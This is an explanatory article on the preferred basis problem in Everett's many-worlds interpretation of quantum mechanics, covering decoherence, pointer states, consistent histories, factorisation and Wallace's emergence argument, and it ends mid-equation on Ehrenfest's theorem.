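# The preferred basis problem in many-worlds quantum mechanics

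## What has to be fixed before there are many worlds

The preferred basis problem is a difficulty for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, also called the Everett interpretation, which Hugh Everett III proposed in 1957. In this interpretation, the universe has a single quantum state, the universal wavefunction, which always changes smoothly under one equation. It contains many worlds, or branches, each roughly like the one people see around them. But any quantum state can be written as a sum of parts in infinitely many ways, and in most of them the parts look nothing like worlds. Something must therefore determine which parts count as worlds, and the problem is to say what it is and whether quantum mechanics already contains it.

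### Quantum states and the measurement problem

A classical particle has a position and a momentum (its mass times its velocity), which, together with the forces on it, determine its later motion. A quantum particle instead has a state, written |ψ⟩. As Wallace (2026) explains in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, one can present the state of a carbon atom as a wavefunction that gives a complex number, called an amplitude, for every position in space. One can equally well present it as a wavefunction that gives an amplitude for every momentum. The Fourier transform, a standard mathematical operation, converts either wavefunction into the other without losing any information.

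If |a⟩ and |b⟩ are possible states of a system, then so is their superposition α|a⟩ + β|b⟩, where α and β are complex numbers. When |a⟩ and |b⟩ are orthogonal (at right angles, as vectors), the squared magnitudes of α and β sum to one. A basis is a set of mutually orthogonal states that can be combined in this way to form every state of the system. Choosing a basis is much like choosing the axes on a map, because it changes a state's coordinates but not the state itself.

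The simplest example is spin, a property of particles loosely like rotation. A measurement of an atom's spin along a vertical axis has two possible results, up and down, with corresponding states |↑⟩ and |↓⟩. These form a basis. So do the two sideways states

|+⟩ = (|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|↑⟩ − |↓⟩)/√2.

Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. An atom in the state |+⟩ therefore has a one-half probability of giving "up" in a vertical measurement.

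Interference rules out reading a superposition of up and down as plain ignorance of which one the atom really is. In Wallace's example, an experimenter fires carbon atoms at a barrier with two slits. The wavefunction beyond the barrier is ψ₁ + ψ₂, one piece from each slit, and the probability of an impact at a given spot is |ψ₁ + ψ₂|². This differs from |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² by a cross term, which can be negative. As a result, atoms reach some spots through either slit alone but hardly ever reach them when both slits are open.

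Between measurements, the state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic and linear. Linear means that a sum of states evolves into the sum of what each would have become separately. Textbooks in the tradition of the mathematician John von Neumann add a second law for measurements, called collapse, by which the state jumps at random to the part that matches the result. But the theory doesn't define measurement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics* points out, so it has no rule for when collapse replaces the Schrödinger equation. Measuring devices are also made of atoms. If the Schrödinger equation governs atoms, it ought to govern the device too, and then collapse never happens. These difficulties are called the measurement problem.

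### Everett's recording device

Everett illustrated the conflict with a story in his long dissertation, which he drafted by 1956 but which was first published in Everett, Wheeler and colleagues (1973), *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*. An observer A, alone in a sealed room, measures a system and writes the result in a notebook. A believes that the state collapsed. Outside, an observer B knows the quantum state of the whole room and uses the Schrödinger equation to compute its state a week later, which is a superposition of different notebook entries. When B opens the door and reads one entry, B can apparently claim to have made both the entry and A's memory of writing it definite.

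In *"Relative State" Formulation of Quantum Mechanics*, Everett (1957) accepted B's description as correct and applied it without exception. He dropped collapse and treated the observer as another physical system, a machine with a memory. One finds what an observer would experience by working out what the memory would contain.

Let |A₀⟩ be the state of a device that is ready to measure vertical spin, and |A↑⟩ and |A↓⟩ its states after it has recorded "up" or "down". A device that works properly, and leaves the atom's spin undisturbed, obeys two rules:

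|↑⟩|A₀⟩ → |↑⟩|A↑⟩ and |↓⟩|A₀⟩ → |↓⟩|A↓⟩.

Now send in an atom in the state |+⟩. Linearity leaves no choice about the outcome:

(|↑⟩|A↑⟩ + |↓⟩|A↓⟩)/√2.

The atom and device are now entangled, so neither has a state of its own, only a state relative to the other. Relative to the atom being up, the device reads "up". If the device measures the same atom again, the result is a sum of two parts, one in which its memory holds "up, up" and another in which it holds "down, down". In each part, the memory looks as it would if the first measurement had collapsed the state. After measurements on N separate atoms there are 2ᴺ parts, which Everett called branches, each with its own sequence of results. Everett answered the objection that nobody feels any branching by saying that nobody feels the earth move either, and that in both cases the theory predicts that we feel nothing.

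*The Everett Interpretation* (Saunders 2021) defends this as ordinary scientific method, the same method Galileo used when he asked what passengers on a moving ship would notice. The argument is hard to fault as an account of what each record would look like, but it starts from the states |A↑⟩ and |A↓⟩, which Everett assumed without deriving them.

### One state, several lists

Define two further states of the device:

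|A+⟩ = (|A↑⟩ + |A↓⟩)/√2 and |A−⟩ = (|A↑⟩ − |A↓⟩)/√2.

In each of them the device is in a superposition of both pointer readings. Multiplying out gives

|+⟩|A+⟩ = ½(|↑⟩|A↑⟩ + |↑⟩|A↓⟩ + |↓⟩|A↑⟩ + |↓⟩|A↓⟩)

|−⟩|A−⟩ = ½(|↑⟩|A↑⟩ − |↑⟩|A↓⟩ − |↓⟩|A↑⟩ + |↓⟩|A↓⟩).

When one adds the two lines the mixed terms cancel, and what remains is |↑⟩|A↑⟩ + |↓⟩|A↓⟩. Hence

(|↑⟩|A↑⟩ + |↓⟩|A↓⟩)/√2 = (|+⟩|A+⟩ + |−⟩|A−⟩)/√2.

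The two sides are the same vector. The left side looks like a list of two worlds, one where the device reads "up" and one where it reads "down". The right side also has two terms, but the device has no definite reading in either. The number of terms also depends on the basis. The same state has four terms if we use the sideways basis for the atom and the pointer readings for the device, and only one in a basis that includes the whole state.

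Why then does the first sum list worlds and the second not? It will not do to answer that pointers are always seen to point somewhere, since that is what the theory has to explain. A more promising reply relies on the amplitudes, which in this example are equal. Suppose they are 0.6 and 0.8. A theorem then guarantees that there is only one way to write the state as a sum of pairs in which the atom's states are orthogonal and the device's states are orthogonal too. As Saunders recounts, much work into the 1980s tried to define a unique basis along these lines. But one can still expand the unequal state as

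|+⟩(0.6|A↑⟩ + 0.8|A↓⟩)/√2 + |−⟩(0.6|A↑⟩ − 0.8|A↓⟩)/√2,

and these two terms are orthogonal to each other, because |+⟩ and |−⟩ are. The theorem excludes this sum only for someone who has already decided that the device's states must be orthogonal as well. It also takes for granted a factorisation, that is, a division of the total state space into subsystems, here an atom and a device. And where amplitudes are equal it gives no answer at all.

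The interaction distinguishes the two sums better than the final state does. If the atom goes in as |−⟩, the outcome is (|+⟩|A−⟩ + |−⟩|A+⟩)/√2. So |A+⟩ appears whether the atom went in as |+⟩ or as |−⟩, and is a record of neither, whereas |A↑⟩ appears only if the atom's initial state had an "up" component. This asymmetry is real, but it comes from a device built to measure vertical spin, and Everett's theory was supposed to give measurement no special role. Saunders regards the question of what defines the branches where there are no experiments as the most serious difficulty Everett left behind.

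This problem is easily confused with two others. The first is why an observer sees a single result. In Everett's machine example, the answer is that every branch contains exactly one record, but this assumes that the branches are those with definite records. The second is what it means to call a result probable when all the results occur, which also presupposes a list of branches for the probabilities to attach to. In an earlier essay of the same title (2001), Saunders similarly separates how certain quantities come to be preferred from how particular values get assigned to them. Adopting many worlds is meant to deal with the values, but it does not determine which quantities are preferred.

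The timing of a split, however, is part of the basis problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* explains that a world has split when a new term appears in the universal state, and that whether a new term has appeared depends on the basis in which the state is written. Even once the pointer basis is chosen, a split has no exact moment. In the measurement model used in DeWitt's *Quantum mechanics and reality* (1970), the device's wavefunction starts as a single packet, and the interaction gradually separates it into one packet for each result. The measurement is good once the gaps between the packets are much larger than their widths. Because "much larger" is a matter of degree, whether a split has happened is also a matter of degree in this model.

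### Answers that add to the theory

One response is to deny that a preferred basis is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Everett as taking this position. On this reading, every branch in every decomposition is real in the same sense, and the theory only needs some decomposition to contain an observer with the right records. The branch containing |A+⟩ is then as real as the branch containing |A↑⟩. The encyclopedia judges this a weak standard for a physical theory, and most later writers have wanted a definite set of worlds.

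Bryce DeWitt, the physicist who popularized the interpretation and named it "many worlds", was one of them. He held that the mathematics of quantum mechanics yields its own interpretation, given one further postulate, the "postulate of complexity", which says that the world must be complicated enough to be "decomposable into systems and apparatuses". Given that division, the measurement interaction defines the branches as it did in the example. But measuring devices are now among the basic assumptions of a theory that was attractive because it did without them, and Saunders asks what we should say about a world that contains no devices. DeWitt also wrote that every quantum transition in every remote galaxy splits the earth into copies, which goes well beyond what a postulate about apparatuses can support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it has become as hard to say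 when worlds split as to say when states collapse, so the measurement problem returns.

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch tried to replace the postulate with an exact rule. He proposed to add to quantum mechanics an "interpretation basis", which the state of the universe and its law of motion would determine at every instant. Stapp, in *The Basis Problem in Many-Worlds Theories*, goes through the construction, which has three steps:

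- Deutsch divides the universe into subsystems. He considers a model world with a finite number of states and requires each subsystem to have a prime number of them, so that a world of six states would divide into a part with two and a part with three.
- The split happens when the interaction between the observed and the observing subsystem ends.
- The basis itself is meant to follow from the requirement that no influence travel faster than light.

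Each step has a problem. A real particle has infinitely many states, and Stapp sees no indication of how a rule about prime numbers would carry over to it. Real interactions weaken but never quite vanish, so the moment of splitting is undefined. The last step has the most serious problem. The philosophers Sara Foster and Harvey Brown found that the equation which gives the basis does not follow from Deutsch's premises unless a collapse occurs, which his proposal was meant to avoid. They also questioned whether his conditions always have exactly one solution. Stapp cites a 1989 report by the philosopher Michael Lockwood that Deutsch had so far found no plausible reply. Still, the attempt showed that a full answer would have to specify a factorisation, a time and a basis, all from the state and its dynamics alone.

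Albert and Loewer (1988), in *Interpreting the many worlds interpretation*, proposed that the mind supplies the missing structure. Suppose a person reads the pointer, and let |B↑⟩ and |B↓⟩ be the brain states of believing "up" and believing "down". Without collapse the brain ends in a superposition of the two, yet nobody experiences a superposition of beliefs. Albert and Loewer first considered giving each person one non-physical mind, which jumps at random to one of the two states with the Born probability. But then the brain in the other branch has no mind, and two friends who compare notes may each be talking to a body without a mind. So they gave every person an infinite set of minds, each of which jumps independently. With amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, about 36 per cent of the minds come to believe "up" and 64 per cent "down".

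The many-minds theory settles which alternatives count. A law connecting brains with minds attaches minds to |B↑⟩ and |B↓⟩ and never to a sum of them, so physics needs no preferred basis. Hemmo and Pitowsky (2001), in *Probability and Nonlocality in Many Minds Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, argue that the theory also makes coherent sense of quantum probabilities, though with a weak form of nonlocality, and that Deutsch's 1985 proposal does not. The theory's dualism is a more serious drawback. A person's brain fixes what proportion of the minds hold each belief, but no physical fact fixes what any one mind believes. Pointers and planets have no definite positions, and people merely perceive them as if they did. The law linking brains to minds has no support apart from the need for it, so the theory in effect postulates a preferred basis in psychology instead of physics.

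### Everett's own suggestion

The long dissertation contains a different idea, which few readers noticed and which adds nothing to the theory. Everett asked how there can be solid objects if wavefunctions spread. His example was a cannonball. Its centre of mass starts out in a narrow packet of width σ₀, and after a time t the width σ satisfies

σ² = σ₀² + ħ²t²/(4σ₀²m²),

where m is the mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a five-kilogram ball and an initial width of a millionth of a millimetre, spreading to one millimetre would take more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. Given long enough, though, or a measurement that couples the ball to an atom, its position does become indefinite. Even so the particles do not drift apart one by one. Forces bind them, so that for any given position of the centre the rest lie around it in the shape of a ball. The state is a superposition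 of cannonballs in different places, and not a smear of iron.

Everett then generalised to any collection of large objects. At any instant, we can write its state as a sum of states in each of which every object has a fairly definite position and momentum. Quantum mechanics forbids exact values of both at once, but Everett used a basis from von Neumann whose states are nearly definite in both. The product of the two uncertainties is about 3,600 times the minimum that quantum mechanics allows, but this is still far too small to notice in a cannonball. He added that each of these states evolves approximately as classical mechanics requires if the masses are large or the times short.

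This criterion separates the two sums in the spin measurement. The pointer is in one place in |A↑⟩ but in two places in |A+⟩, so |A+⟩ is not one of the localised states. This choice does not depend on any feature of measurement or minds. Saunders goes further than Everett and holds that branching occurs where the classical approximation fails for one of these moving states, so the dynamics that defines the worlds also determines roughly when they divide.

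However, Everett showed only that one can divide the state in this way. Many such bases exist, because one may choose the width of the packets freely. Saunders does not see this as a problem, because each basis divides the same reality. It matters more whether the components interfere with one another. Linearity does not prevent this, although Everett thought it did. The two waves that leave a pair of slits are orthogonal and remain so, yet they interfere at the screen. Such interference is far less likely for an object with very many particles, since every particle would have to take part. But the dissertation has no calculation of how unlikely it is, or of what a pointer's surroundings do to a state like |A+⟩. Those calculations came later, with the theory of decoherence.

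## How decoherence singles out some states, and where it stops

Air molecules and photons constantly bounce off a real pointer, in directions that depend on its position. These collisions entangle the pointer with its surroundings and almost eliminate interference between certain of the pointer's states, a process called decoherence. The physicists H. Dieter Zeh and Wojciech Zurek developed the theory of decoherence from the 1970s onwards, and it adds nothing to the Schrödinger equation.

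### The overlap between two environments

Let |E₀⟩ be the initial state of the environment, which here means everything except the atom and the device. A pointer that reads "up" turns it into |E↑⟩, and one that reads "down" turns it into |E↓⟩. The spin measurement then ends in the state

(|↑⟩|A↑⟩|E↑⟩ + |↓⟩|A↓⟩|E↓⟩)/√2.

Someone who can measure only the atom and the device gets every prediction from their reduced density matrix, a table of numbers that one calculates by summing over the states of the environment. Write |1⟩ for |↑⟩|A↑⟩ and |2⟩ for |↓⟩|A↓⟩. The matrix is

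ρ = ½(|1⟩⟨1| + |2⟩⟨2| + r|1⟩⟨2| + r\*|2⟩⟨1|), with r = ⟨E↓|E↑⟩.

The first two terms lie on the diagonal of the table and give each reading a probability of one half. The other two are the interference terms. Their size depends on r, the overlap of the two environment states, which is 1 if the states are the same and 0 if they are orthogonal. Suppose r is real and someone tests whether the atom and device are in the state (|1⟩ + |2⟩)/√2. The test succeeds with probability (1 + r)/2. It always succeeds if there is no environment, but when r = 0 it succeeds half the time, just as it would if the pair were in either |1⟩ or |2⟩ and nobody knew which.

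A single photon that scatters off the pointer may leave in nearly the same state for both readings, with an overlap of, say, 0.9. The overlaps of separate photons multiply, so a hundred such photons have an overlap of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the test now succeeds with probability 0.50001.

Schlosshauer's *Decoherence, the measurement problem, and interpretations of quantum mechanics* works through a model of Zurek's in which one spin interacts with N others. If each of the others starts in an equal superposition of up and down, the interference between the first spin's up and down states is multiplied by r = cos(g₁t)cos(g₂t)…cos(g_N t), where t is the time and the g's are the strengths of the interactions. Averaged over a long time, r² is 2⁻ᴺ, which for a hundred spins is about 10⁻³⁰. The interference eventually returns because cosines repeat, but for an environment of everyday size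 this can take longer than the age of the universe. The faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe is enough to decohere a grain of dust.

Decoherence leaves both terms in the total state. Their interference can no longer be detected without measuring the environment as well, and the reduced density matrix looks like a description of ignorance about which term is actual, although it isn't one. This is a shortcoming for a collapse theory, but an Everettian wants both terms to remain and needs decoherence only to determine which terms they are.

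### Why a diagonal matrix does not pick a basis

Diagonalising the reduced density matrix is not a reliable way to identify the worlds. Every density matrix is diagonal in some basis, as Zurek himself has stressed, and in the spin example with equal amplitudes that basis is either not unique or the wrong one. When r = 0, the matrix is ½(|1⟩⟨1| + |2⟩⟨2|), which is diagonal in every basis of the subspace that |1⟩ and |2⟩ span, including the basis made up of (|1⟩ + |2⟩)/√2 and (|1⟩ − |2⟩)/√2. When r = 0.00003, the matrix is diagonal only in the basis of those two superpositions, and neither of them has a definite pointer reading.

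Zurek's 1981 criterion is stability. The device holds a record of the atom's spin, and the record is useful only if the environment leaves it intact. If the device is in |A↑⟩, the passing photons turn |A↑⟩|E₀⟩ into |A↑⟩|E↑⟩, and the reading does not change. But they turn |A+⟩|E₀⟩ into (|A↑⟩|E↑⟩ + |A↓⟩|E↓⟩)/√2, and checking the device for |A+⟩ or |A−⟩ then gives |A−⟩ with probability (1 − r)/2, which soon approaches one half. A record in the sideways states therefore survives only a few photons. Zurek called the durable states pointer states. Mathematically, the projection P onto a pointer state must commute with the interaction H between device and environment, so that PH = HP.

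This also solves a problem with the older approach, which used pairs of states and could not single out a basis when the amplitudes were equal. Schlosshauer cites a theorem that if a state of three subsystems can be written as a sum of matched triples, like the one above, then there is only one way to do so, whatever the amplitudes, under mild conditions on the states. The theorem does not guarantee that such a sum exists or identify the states in it, so stability is still needed for that.

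Forces depend on distance, so the interaction between a large object and its surroundings usually commutes with position, and the object's pointer states have fairly definite positions. Small systems can have other stable states. If the environment changes slowly compared with the system, the stable states have definite energy, as in many atoms. If the system's own dynamics and its interaction with the environment are about equally strong, the stable states are packets narrow in both position and momentum, much like those in Everett's account of the cannonball. The surroundings matter more than size. For example, chemists always find a sugar molecule left-handed or right-handed, never in a state of definite energy, because colliding air molecules are sensitive to its shape.

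### The sieve and the copies

In realistic cases PH = HP holds only approximately, so Zurek and his colleagues replaced it with the predictability sieve, which ranks the possible states of a system by how entangled each becomes when it interacts with the environment. The pointer states are those that become least entangled. A common measure is the purity, the sum of the squared magnitudes of all the entries in the reduced density matrix, which is 1 for a system that is not entangled. In the example, |A↑⟩ keeps a purity of 1. For |A+⟩ the purity is (1 + r²)/2, which is 0.905 after one photon, 0.56 after ten and practically 0.5, the minimum, after a hundred. Other measures of entanglement could give different rankings. Physicists have checked that the rankings agree for simple models such as oscillators, and hope that they agree for large objects generally.

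Zurek later argued, in *Quantum Darwinism, classical reality, and the randomness of quantum jumps* (2014), that we experience a classical world because only selected states survive monitoring by the environment. Quantum Darwinism is the further idea that these states also leave many copies of themselves in the environment. We see an object by intercepting a small part of the light it scatters, and other people intercept other parts. If the photon states corresponding to "up" and "down" have an overlap of 0.9, a hundred photons are enough, in principle, to tell the two apart with an error rate below one in a billion. Ten million scattered photons contain a hundred thousand such batches. Learning the sign that distinguishes |1⟩ + |2⟩ from |1⟩ − |2⟩, however, would require a joint measurement on the atom, the device and practically every photon.

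Quantum discord measures the part of a correlation that has no classical counterpart. In *Branching States as The Emergent Structure of a Quantum Universe*, Touil, Anza and colleagues (2024) proved that discord vanishes only if the joint state of system and environment has the branching form. When the discord is small, the state is close to that form. Zurek's own position is less clear. The publisher of his book *Decoherence and Quantum Darwinism* (2025) presents the approach as reconciling many worlds with the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional view associated with Niels Bohr, but this doesn't imply that Zurek thinks every branch is real.

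### Histories

Pointer states describe a system at one moment, but a branch contains a sequence of events over time. Between 1984 and 1990, Robert Griffiths, Roland Omnès, Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle developed the consistent histories formalism, also called decoherent histories, to describe such sequences.

A projection P picks out the part of a state for which some statement is true, for instance that the pointer lies in the left half of the dial. At each of several times one chooses a set of projections for alternatives that exclude one another and together cover every case. These are usually coarse-grained, so that one broad alternative covers many microscopic ones. A history is a choice of one alternative at each time, and its component of the wavefunction is

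|a⟩ = PₙUₙ…P₂U₂P₁U₁|ψ₀⟩,

where |ψ₀⟩ is the initial state and each U is the Schrödinger evolution from one time to the next. The squared length of |a⟩ is the natural candidate for the history's probability. But probabilities have to add up: if a and b are two histories, the probability of "a or b" should be the sum of theirs. For the components,

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2Re⟨a|b⟩,

so the sum rule requires the last term to vanish. A set of histories decoheres when ⟨a|b⟩ is zero, or very nearly zero, for every pair in it.

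The two-slit experiment fails this condition. Let history a be "through slit 1, then to spot x on the screen", and history b the same with slit 2. The full waves from the two slits are orthogonal, but the projection onto x keeps only the part of each wave at that spot. The overlap of those parts, ⟨a|b⟩, gives the cross term of the interference pattern, which is generally not zero. So "the atom went through slit 1 and landed at x" has no defined probability in this set of histories. If a stray photon leaves the slits in state |e₁⟩ or |e₂⟩ depending on the atom's path, the cross term is multiplied by ⟨e₁|e₂⟩. When this factor is small, the two histories have ordinary probabilities.

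### Stapp's continuum

Stapp accepts that decoherence favours narrow packets, but objects that they do not form a basis. A packet of the form exp(−a²(x′ − x)²), centred at x, has an overlap of exp(−a²d²/2) with the same packet moved a distance d. This overlap is never exactly zero, so no two packets are orthogonal, and there is a packet for every x, so they are not countable. The usual rule for probabilities needs a countable set of distinct, orthogonal alternatives, but even the packets centred within a tiny interval together span a large part of the whole state space. Diagonalising the reduced density matrix does give orthogonal states, but these spread over large distances and do not resemble a pointer at a definite position.

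One reply is that histories can use alternatives other than the packets, such as cells a tenth of a millimetre wide on the dial. The projections onto these cells are countable and exactly orthogonal, and they decohere well if the environment distinguishes positions much more finely than that. A second reply is that overlapping packets can belong to orthogonal branches, because a branch includes the environment. Riedel (2025) points out in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!* that two branches may even bring an object to the same place at the same time and still be orthogonal, since the surroundings contain different records of how it got there.

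In *Emergent classicality and wavefunction branching in an isolated quantum many-body system*, Pilatowsky-Cameo, Cotler and colleagues (2026) calculated this in a model with the feature Stapp complains of, packets that overlap and form a continuum. They simulated a hundred or more interacting spins. The packets form a continuum because the large-scale variable, the direction of the total spin, can vary continuously over a sphere. The microscopic arrangement of the spins takes the place of an outside environment. The team projected onto packets at five successive times and compared pairs of branches. The overlap between two branches' microscopic records fell exponentially with the squared distance between their paths, summed over time. Without the weak random couplings that create the records, all the branches had the same record and could interfere.

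However, two paths that stay very close together have similar records, which are not orthogonal. The dynamics also do not determine where one cell ends and the next begins. Stapp is therefore right that the Schrödinger equation does not supply an exact list of worlds. The replies establish that it supplies many nearly equivalent lists, which differ only at a scale nobody would notice. His objection succeeds if a theory of many worlds needs more than that.

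### Too many consistent sets

In 1996 Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent showed that the consistency condition excludes little. Suppose an atom starts in |+⟩, nothing disturbs it, and a later measurement finds its vertical spin. One set of histories describes whether the atom was in |+⟩ or |−⟩ at some time in between. Its histories with non-zero components are "plus, then up" and "plus, then down", with components |↑⟩/√2 and |↓⟩/√2. These components are orthogonal, so the set is consistent. A second set, which describes whether the atom was in |↑⟩ or |↓⟩ at that time, is also consistent. If the measurement finds "up", the first set implies that the atom was certainly in |+⟩ beforehand, and the second implies that it was certainly in |↑⟩. No projection represents both statements together, so the sets cannot be combined.

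An Everettian can answer this example by pointing out that both sets lead to the same two components, and so to the same branches, and differ only in the history they assign to each branch. But a set of histories with only one time is consistent in any basis, because its components are orthogonal from the start, so the consistency condition does not settle the first section's choice between pointer readings and their superpositions. Dowker and Kent also showed that histories that have been roughly classical up to now can continue in consistent sets that are not classical at all, so consistency alone gives no reason to expect the world to remain roughly classical.

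Further conditions are needed, and the obvious candidates are the ones already described, that the alternatives leave many durable records and follow roughly classical laws. These conditions exclude the strange sets. But Riedel notes that there is no systematic rule for choosing the variables or the coarse-graining, and that experts do it case by case. The right variables also change over time. For example, a cup stops being a good variable when somebody drops it and it breaks.

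### The division into systems

Everything so far has assumed a factorisation into atom, device and environment. Zurek acknowledged in 1998 that his programme had often taken this for granted. Hemmo and Shenker, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation of quantum mechanics needs more than Hilbert space*, object that one could also divide the world into an electron, the left half of the observer's brain together with a cubic metre of air, and everything else. Defenders of many worlds usually reply that interactions are local and so favour well-localised objects. Hemmo and Shenker answer that both the interactions and their locality depend on the division, so the reply assumes what it should explain.

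Half a brain and a cubic metre of air, as in their example, are still made of ordinary particles. Regrouping the particles changes which part one calls the environment, but the component in which the pointer reads "up" remains the same vector. Factorisations that break up the particles themselves are more troublesome. For example, one can describe the four possible combinations of an atom's spin and a device's reading by two new "subsystems". One specifies whether spin and reading agree, and the other specifies the sign between the two terms of the superposition. The entangled state (|↑⟩|A↑⟩ + |↓⟩|A↓⟩)/√2 is now "agree" and "plus", with no entanglement between the new subsystems and therefore no decoherence.

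Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, tried to derive the factorisation instead of assuming it. They start with only the Hamiltonian, the operator that generates the Schrödinger evolution, and consider every way of dividing the state space into two parts of given sizes. For each division they calculate how fast an unentangled, localised state becomes entangled with the other part, and how fast it spreads out. They express both as entropies and choose the division that minimises the larger one. Most Hamiltonians have no good division. Under a typical one, Schrödinger's cat would split into exponentially many branches in the number of its atoms, instead of two. The existence of a good division in our world is therefore a substantial fact about its dynamics, independent of how anyone describes it. Hemmo and Shenker could still ask why the division with stable objects should be the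 one that matters, since stability is itself a feature of experience.

The method can also give more than one answer. In *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*, Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) searched small systems by computer and found that one Hamiltonian can allow several factorisations with stable pointer states, some of which do not match any ordinary notion of locality. Requiring local interactions instead, meaning that each interaction involves only a few subsystems, gives a better result. According to the survey in *Wave packets from the spectrum* (2026), by Cao, Friedrich and colleagues, such a factorisation is essentially unique if it exists, although most Hamiltonians have no exact one. But Cao and colleagues also took a random Hamiltonian and found variables in which it describes wave packets moving along a line. If almost any dynamics can be described this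 way, the fact that ours can be explains less.

Stoica (2026), in *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism*, argues that no derivation of this kind can fully succeed. Evolution turns today's state into a later one without changing the Hamiltonian, so the two moments are mathematically identical unless subsystems or positions have already been chosen. A rule that uses only the Hamiltonian and the state, and gives one answer, must therefore give the same description of the world at both moments, so the description never changes. A rule that gives several answers leaves the choice open. Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025), in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory*, offered a unique factorisation as a counterexample. In *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (2026), Stoica replied that their construction stipulates infinitely many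 facts about entanglement, and conflicts with observation unless these are adjusted from moment to moment. Stoica's argument looks sound against the view that a vector and a Hamiltonian are all there is. It does not apply to a many-worlds theory that takes particles or regions of space as given, as ordinary quantum mechanics does.

Two recent proposals define branches in that more modest way, and neither needs a division into object and environment. Both use quantum complexity, which is roughly the number of elementary steps a process requires, where each step acts on a few neighbouring sites. Jordan Taylor and Ian McCulloch's definition, published in 2025, counts two components as branches if a simple process can tell them apart but only a very complex one can make them interfere. A row of spins in a superposition of all up and all down qualifies, because measuring one spin distinguishes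 the two cases but making them interfere requires an operation on every spin. Don Weingarten's definition, from 2022, selects the decomposition that minimises the average squared complexity of the branches plus a constant b times the entropy of their weights. A further split is therefore favoured only if it reduces the average squared complexity by more than b times the entropy it adds.

Riedel finds that each definition has an advantage the other lacks. Taylor and McCulloch's criterion has a clear physical motivation, but several incompatible decompositions of the same state can satisfy it. Weingarten's gives exactly one decomposition, but it depends on the unexplained constant b, and its sharp threshold fits poorly with decoherence, which is gradual. It may also conflict with experiments that show interference over long distances. Both definitions rely on a notion of which sites are neighbours,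 and Hemmo and Shenker think this is already more structure than the quantum state contains.

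## Whether worlds can be patterns in the wavefunction

Stapp complains that the Schrödinger equation supplies no exact list of worlds, but Saunders and Wallace deny that a many-worlds theory needs one. They hold that worlds are related to the wavefunction roughly as tigers are related to atoms. Tigers exist even though no law of atomic physics includes them and nobody can say exactly which molecules belong to one.

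### From tigers to worlds

This view answers an objection that Adrian Kent made in 1990. Kent allowed that one may picture two components of the wavefunction as two worlds, but he pointed out that this goes beyond the axioms, which contain nothing about multiple worlds. An Everettian must then apparently either write worlds into the axioms or admit that they are an illusion. Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, rejects both options, since the axioms of physics contain no haircuts, languages or tigers either. The argument that he and Saunders offer instead has four premises:

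1. The wavefunction describes physical reality and always obeys the Schrödinger equation.
2. Large-scale objects are patterns in something more basic, and a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well.
3. Decoherence produces patterns in the wavefunction that follow nearly classical laws and hardly disturb one another.
4. Theories that include those patterns explain and predict well.

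The patterns are therefore real. Each behaves like a roughly classical world, and the Schrödinger equation gives none of them special status, so there are many such worlds.

In his 2026 chapter, Wallace defends the first premise by elimination. He argues that interference rules out reading the wavefunction as an expression of mere ignorance of the facts. He also argues that the wavefunction cannot be only a tool for predicting measurements, because physicists now use quantum mechanics to design and analyse the measuring devices themselves, which leaves no separate classical facts for the predictions to be about. He concludes that the wavefunction describes what is there.

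The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Wallace calls Dennett's criterion, after the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It says that the existence of a pattern "as a real thing depends on the usefulness" of theories that include it. By usefulness he means explanatory power and reliable prediction. To learn how the tigers in India's Kanha National Park hunt, one could in principle solve about 10³⁵ equations for the park's molecules. No computer could do this, and even a perfect simulation would duplicate the park without explaining anything in it. A biologist who describes cells accepts a small risk of error, because regularities among cells have exceptions, but understands far more. A zoologist who describes tigers, deer and camouflage makes the same trade-off again.

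Wallace's second example is the phonon, a vibration in a crystal that behaves like a particle. Phonons can appear and disappear, they scatter neutrons, and experimenters can sometimes time their flight, but a phonon is only a pattern in the motion of the crystal's atoms. Describing it as a particle explains something only if it decays slowly compared with its time of flight. There is no exact decay time below which phonons cease to exist, just as there is no exact line where a mountain ends.

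On the third premise, Wallace agrees with the critics that decoherence is too inexact and too permissive to be a fundamental law. But he uses it to find patterns, not to define the laws. He says physicists found the classical patterns by making "a fairly unprincipled choice of system-environment split" and then noticing that something interesting happened. Similarly, no procedure leads automatically from molecules to tigers. He would answer the factorisation problem the same way.

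A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the wavefunction merely simulates classical worlds. Wallace replies that a simulated tiger differs from a real one in two ways. The simulated tiger depends on a computer, whereas a real tiger can interact with the computer but doesn't depend on it, and the simulated tiger is made of the wrong material. Either difference would count against branches only if we already knew that our own world is not a pattern in a wavefunction.

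Kent's objection fails if it means that anything missing from the axioms is unreal, because tigers would then be unreal too. The weaker objection that something must justify the step from the axioms to the worlds still stands. In this argument, Dennett's criterion justifies that step.

### A basis as a choice of coordinates

Saunders compares choosing a basis with choosing coordinates in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Some coordinates suit the distribution of matter better than others, but choosing them doesn't change that distribution. Similarly, he says, certain branches evolve according to certain rules whichever basis is chosen.

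A single heavy particle shows what such a rule is. According to Ehrenfest's theorem, a standard result, the average position ⟨x⟩ of a particle of mass m obeys

m d²⟨x⟩/dt² = ⟨F(x)⟩,

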